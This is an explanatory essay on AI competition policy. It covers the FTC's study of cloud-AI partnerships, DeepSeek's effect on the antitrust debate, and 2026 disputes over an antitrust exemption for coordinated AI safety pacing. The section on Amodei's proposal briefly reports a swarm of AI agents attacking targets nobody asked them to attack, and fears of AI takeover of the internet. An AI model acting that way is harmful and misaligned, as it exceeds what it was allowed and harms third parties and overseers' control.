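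Staff also thought the partnerships could make it harder for a developer to change clouds. Spending commitments, exclusivity clauses and fees for moving data out all add to the difficulty. The technical work can also be slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon's and Google's AI chips were available only through their own clouds, so a developer that had written its software for those chips would have to switch chips when it switched clouds.

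The last concern was cloud providers' access to sensitive information. A provider may know a partner's revenue, its customers' habits and how it trains its models, and may use this information to build a competing product. Providers that sell many companies' models can see which ones are popular, including models from developers they have no stake in. One company's document mentioned the risk that cloud providers would clone their partners' research.

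FTC staff had contracts and internal documents as evidence of the partnerships' terms, but little more than reasons to suspect that the partnerships affected competition. They did not collect evidence from any competitors or customers the partnerships might have harmed. They wrote that the study was not a formal legal or economic analysis, and they did not judge whether any company had broken the law.

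### The partial dissent

All five commissioners voted to publish the report, according to the FTC. The two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, objected only to the section on areas to watch. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) argued that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions about AI. He advised readers to skip the section or to read it "with tremendous skepticism". Staff had heavily qualified the section themselves, so this was a fair complaint about how much weight it deserved, though it doesn't show that any of the concerns was wrong.

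Ferguson also warned that hasty regulation could strangle AI or drive its development to hostile countries. But he thought AI might be the most serious challenge yet to the big technology firms' dominance, and he wanted the FTC to stop those firms from controlling AI developers to blunt that challenge. This differs from the usual national champions argument because he wanted to protect the challengers.

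Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, wanted the FTC to act cautiously "to keep America first when it comes to AI". She nevertheless wrote that the findings left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play a significant part in shaping AI markets. She suggested that future work look at whether contracts between such companies restrict free speech.

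### Rivalry and concentration

ITIF saw the same deals as a sign of healthy competition. Its early 2025 commentary, *Why Is the FTC Working With Temu While China Advances in AI?*, points out that Google made its deal with Anthropic within a month of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. In ITIF's view, the big firms invest because they fear each other and China, and start-ups get computing power they could not otherwise afford. By early 2025, Britain's competition authority had closed its inquiries into Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google.

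Anthropic raised money from two competing cloud providers, which is good evidence that the rivalry is real. The rivalry is less help to developers that none of the three providers has chosen to back, such as the start-ups that one provider was turning away in 2023.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that AI is not a natural monopoly, which is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. A developer's costs keep rising with its sales because a model uses computing power for every answer. This weakens the case for a natural monopoly, which rests on the high cost of training a leading model and the very low cost of copying it. Anthropic's recent growth also supports Goldstein and Salib's view. In April 2026 the company announced that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of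 2025. A company founded in 2021 could hardly have grown like that if one supplier had already captured the market.

Anti-monopoly advocates can accept all this about AI models and still worry about the clouds they run on. One of the five companies in the FTC's study believed that only a few companies could improve on the best models of the time, so the market may have room for several firms but not many. AI developers may also have come to depend more on the clouds to sell their models. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). The advocates' complaint is mostly about who controls the things AI developers need, so natural monopoly is too narrow a test for it.

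### The partnerships since the study

Microsoft and OpenAI ended their exclusive arrangement with an amended agreement, which Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs until 2032, is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will normally release products on Microsoft's cloud first, and will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. In October OpenAI began bringing its models to Google's cloud, which put them on all three large American clouds, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). Claude was already available on all three.

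Cloud companies have also invested in each other's AI partners. Amazon completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for about 5% of the company, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, and Microsoft has invested in Anthropic. Anthropic's original backers, Amazon and Google, have increased their commitments too. In April 2026 Amazon invested another $5 billion and said it might add up to $20 billion more. Google planned to invest $10 billion, plus another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026).

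The spending commitments have grown even faster than the investments.

| Partnership | Reported investment, January 2025 | Reported cloud commitment, January 2025 | Cloud commitment, latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75bn | "Billions" | $250bn |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8bn | At least $4bn | At least $110bn |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55bn | At least $3bn | At least $121.3bn |

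The latest Anthropic figures come from the filing for its planned share offering, summarised in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic owes the three cloud companies $276 billion, and another $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the computers. Its customers, however, can leave whenever they like, as *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, so the three clouds account for only about a third.

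Microsoft and OpenAI now depend on each other. In *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 陆 (2026) reported that Microsoft received $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and estimated that this was about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue.

These changes partly support ITIF's view, because the developers gained more freedom without a court order. But competition may not be the only cause, since Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board while regulators were examining the relationship. Amazon and Microsoft also now own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and an investor in two competitors has less to gain when one takes customers from the other. The FTC's study, which looked at separate partnerships, did not cover this problem.

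### Later inquiries

The FTC has not publicly brought a case against any of the three partnerships, but it has been investigating Microsoft more broadly. Fortune (2025) reported that Khan personally approved a formal demand for information before she left, and that the inquiry continued under Ferguson, her successor as chair. It covered Microsoft's rules for licensing its software on other companies' clouds as well as its investment in OpenAI. Redmondmag's *Trump Administration Continues Sweeping FTC Prove into Microsoft* (2025) reports that the FTC wanted to know whether Microsoft had designed the investment to avoid a merger review while still gaining control over OpenAI's direction. The FTC also asked why Microsoft had cut spending on its own AI projects after investing. If a partnership led a large company to stop developing a competing model, that would be more direct evidence of lost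 competition than anything in the 2025 findings.

In early 2026 the FTC sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). In September the agency was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic themselves, but over risks to consumers rather than competition, according to Deutscher's *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (2026).

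### Dependence and the contest with China

FTC staff found that cloud providers were by far the largest source of money and computing for OpenAI and Anthropic. Supporters of national champions can argue that two of America's best AI developers would not have got so far without the country's largest firms. Anti-monopoly advocates can reply that a few firms should not have so much say over which developers succeed. Deciding between these arguments would require knowing what OpenAI and Anthropic could have built if they had raised money from one group of investors and rented computers from another. Staff wrote that it was unclear whether the two developers could have got the money and computing without accepting the other terms of the deals.

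Both sides also overstate how stark the choice is, because a cloud provider can own shares in a developer without seeing the developer's customer data or restricting where it sells its models. Banning such access and restrictions might make the investments somewhat less attractive, but most of the reasons for making them would remain. Banning the investments themselves would be much riskier.

The FTC did not ask about China in any of its requests to the companies. The documents can show that leaving Amazon's cloud would be expensive for Anthropic, but the contract might help Chinese developers by slowing Anthropic down, or it might have hurt them by paying for the computers that kept Anthropic ahead.

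## DeepSeek and the 2026 request for an antitrust exemption

The argument about China became much more concrete on 20 January 2025, three days after the FTC published its report on cloud partnerships, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, and its weights are open, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. It performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning models, apparently at a fraction of their cost. DeepSeek's app went to the top of the app-store charts in the United States and abroad, and technology shares fell sharply.

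DeepSeek had estimated the cost of training V3, R1's base model, at about $5.6 million. That covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure still mattered because the case for sparing large firms from antitrust enforcement assumes that only they can afford to compete with China. DeepSeek had grown out of a hedge fund, and US export controls barred it from buying the most advanced American chips.

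### Khan's argument from DeepSeek

The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "A.I.'s Sputnik moment". In *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants*, a New York Times essay published on 4 February, Khan (2025) instead called it a canary in the coal mine, warning that an industry without enough competition becomes vulnerable to Chinese rivals.

The large companies had been telling Washington that they were building the best AI in the world, that progress required enormous spending on chips, energy and computing power, and that the government should therefore protect them from competition. Khan admitted that nobody knew exactly how much more efficient DeepSeek's models were, but she thought its innovations were real and undermined these claims. DeepSeek had challenged the American companies cheaply, even though they had more cash, computing power and data.

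Google, Apple and Amazon helped transform the economy in the 2000s. She attributed their weakness to having since kept their position mainly by buying rivals and shutting others out. Her example of a breakthrough that needed outsiders was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google researchers invented it in 2017, but Google made little use of it until some of them left to join or start other companies.

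Khan contrasted Boeing with the antitrust suits against AT&T, IBM and Microsoft, and concluded that the government should continue its cases against the technology giants and refuse them special protection. She also wanted AI developers to release enough information about their models for small companies to build products without depending on a dominant firm's prices or terms.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had made a similar argument a few days earlier in a TIME article, which Brookings republished as *DeepSeek is not a good reason for Big Tech to become more powerful* (2025). He added evidence from China, where the government had favoured Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba with money and helpful policies, yet DeepSeek came from outside that group. He also pointed out that Google's engineers had built a chatbot more than two years before OpenAI released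 ChatGPT, but managers held it back, possibly because it threatened the search business.

Wheeler also wanted to change how start-ups raise money. Venture capitalists often plan to sell a start-up to a dominant company, so he suggested tax measures, help from the Small Business Administration and easier public share offerings to let more start-ups stay independent.

### Low barriers or weak competition

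The economist Mark Jamison drew nearly the opposite lesson in *DeepSeek's Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy* (2025). He argued that the cases against the giants rest on the assumption that rivals can't obtain the data and computing power they need, and that DeepSeek had just found a way around those barriers. He called Khan's position incoherent because she said both that foreign companies might overtake the giants and that there wasn't enough competition. Steidler made the same complaint in *Lina Khan's Obsessive, Out-the-Door Tech Bashing Op-Ed*, and also objected that she had ignored American venture capital, which leads the world in AI investment.

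The charge of incoherence mostly fails. A company can dominate its home market and later lose to foreign competitors, as the American carmakers did, and anti-monopoly advocates think dominance makes this more likely. In addition, the lawsuits were about search, online shopping and social media. A cheap AI model does not give its developer Facebook's users or Google's position as the default search engine on most phones.

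Jamison's claim that such advantages don't last forever is better supported. In November 2025 a judge rejected the FTC's monopoly case against Meta, partly because TikTok had become a strong competitor. Judge Mehta also took the rise of AI chatbots into account when he chose milder remedies for Google than the Justice Department wanted.

Khan's own inference has a gap, though. AI model development was one of the most competitive parts of the American technology industry in January 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were trying to outdo one another. DeepSeek nearly caught up with them anyway, so its success can't show that more competition would have kept it further behind.

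R1 does support a narrower claim, that a developer needs neither government favour nor the largest budget to come close to the best models. But some of DeepSeek's savings came from building on work that other companies had paid for. It learned from open models released by others, and Jamison mentions reports that it exploited loopholes in American AI platforms. He also points to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of someone else's, often without permission. Developing a leading model may therefore still be very expensive, even if catching up with one is cheap.

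Wheeler's evidence from China is good, but it is only one case. Alibaba, one of the favoured firms, later made some of the world's most widely used open-weight models.

### The gap in December 2026

Nearly two years after R1, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months, though they lead among open-weight models. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so rankings of public models are only a rough measure of the gap.

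Anti-monopoly advocates can point out that the two companies at the top of the rankings began as start-ups. Of the five American firms whose research budgets ITIF emphasises, only Alphabet, Google's parent, makes one of the three top-ranked models. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI, a newsletter, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests.

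Supporters of national champions can answer that both start-ups grew with the big cloud companies' money and computing power. Google's ranking is also awkward for Khan, because the company she criticised for neglecting the transformer now makes one of the best models built on it.

Export controls complicate both readings, because if Chinese developers are behind because they can't buy enough advanced chips, the American lead might have survived under either antitrust policy. Still, the history of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that start-ups backed by large companies can do better than those companies' own AI teams. That is a reason to stop large companies from buying such start-ups outright, but also to let them invest.

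### Amodei's proposal

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves the incumbents, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for relief from antitrust law. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. AI was by then doing much of the work of building its successors, and he feared that AI would advance faster than developers' ability to control it.

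Amodei was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies also wanted a way to slow down, and in July they had asked the US government to help build the tools to do so if necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported.

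Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

The agreement between companies raises an antitrust issue. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Amodei wrote that government mediation would help and that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. No exemption had become law by 18 September.

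Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Suppose three developers agree to warn each other about attacks on their systems. Each can still release whatever it likes, so customers lose little or nothing. If the same three agree not to release a more capable model for six months, customers wait longer for a better product, and the arrangement looks more like an agreement to limit production.

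Good intentions may not protect it under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding in the name of public safety, rejecting the defence that competition itself was unreasonable.

Amodei's request and the national champions argument both involve relief from antitrust law, but their purposes are nearly opposite. ITIF and the former security officials wanted to spare large firms so that those firms could stay ahead of China, while Amodei wanted rivals to be able to slow down together for safety. The legal relief also differs, since sparing Google a break-up would not let it make agreements with OpenAI, and a waiver for safety talks would not let it favour its own products.

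Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, and hoped it would gain "even an extra year or two" for safety work. A lead of only months is too short for that, so either China would have to slow down as well or export controls would have to hold its developers back. Someone who accepts the national champions argument therefore has good reason to oppose the exemption, even though America's leading AI companies would receive it.

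### The lawsuit and the administration's doubts

Two days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had agreed to slow down in improving competing products, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They asked for triple damages and an injunction.

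The plaintiffs relied on press reports and executives' statements, and had no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They wrote that the companies had "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" their agreement. They did not claim the safety concerns were fake, but they used Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky.

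Executives can support a slowdown in public without having agreed on one, and there was little sign of a slowdown that autumn. In November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already commented on 15 September, in what he called a personal opinion. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quoted him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption together. He worried that established developers could afford to comply with new rules and could coordinate with each other, while a start-up would face the cost of the rules alone. His argument resembles the one anti-monopoly advocates make about dominant firms, and it fits his earlier wish to protect challengers to big technology companies.

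The Trump administration later described the companies' efforts as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which goes further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

The White House preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, technology executives signed an accord there. Basu (2026) summed it up in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as a commitment to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. President Trump called it "morally" binding. Khan rejected this approach, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

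Other critics questioned the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed their own structure for safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought Amodei was sincere but argued that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was already winning the commercial race. He was especially doubtful about the outside evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replied that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can fine them heavily.

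### When competition works against safety

Khan values competition because it produces breakthroughs, but Amodei fears that breakthroughs are coming too fast. A developer that spends three more months testing a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. Each company therefore has a reason to test less than it would if the others also waited, and adding competitors can increase the pressure. This is a serious objection to the anti-monopoly view, and even Karpf accepts that an unrestrained race for market share is dangerous.

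Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping advanced AI under control, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Felstead (2026) quotes him in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* and argues that AI companies want to cooperate to prevent a catastrophe but fear antitrust liability. The risk of a lawsuit can be enough to deter a company, because defending a case is expensive and triple damages could be very large. The September lawsuit makes that fear more reasonable, but OpenAI's decision to go ahead without a waiver suggests the fear does not prevent all cooperation.

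In that March article, Felstead proposed that officials use the powers they already had. Miller, a lawyer, likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Agencies have given this kind of reassurance before. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department announced that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns.

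In February 2026 the two agencies asked for public comment on new guidance for business collaborations. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group at George Mason University, welcomed this and argued that cooperation between AI firms can increase competition. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

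Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results or reports of dangerous behaviour. It would give less protection to an agreement to limit the pace of AI development, because customers could still sue even if an agency promised not to. Felstead (2026) himself warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

Congress could avoid much of this problem by setting the limits itself, since companies that obey the same law don't need to agree with each other. Khan has called for legislation on AI, citing how the country governed railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. According to Karpf, she also thinks the FTC could enforce existing rules much more aggressively. In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and limit how fast AI could improve itself.

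Ferguson's concern about newcomers would apply to such a law too. If only rich companies could afford the audits, the law could protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition almost as well as an exemption would. Congress could reduce that risk by applying the most expensive requirements only to developers of the most capable models.
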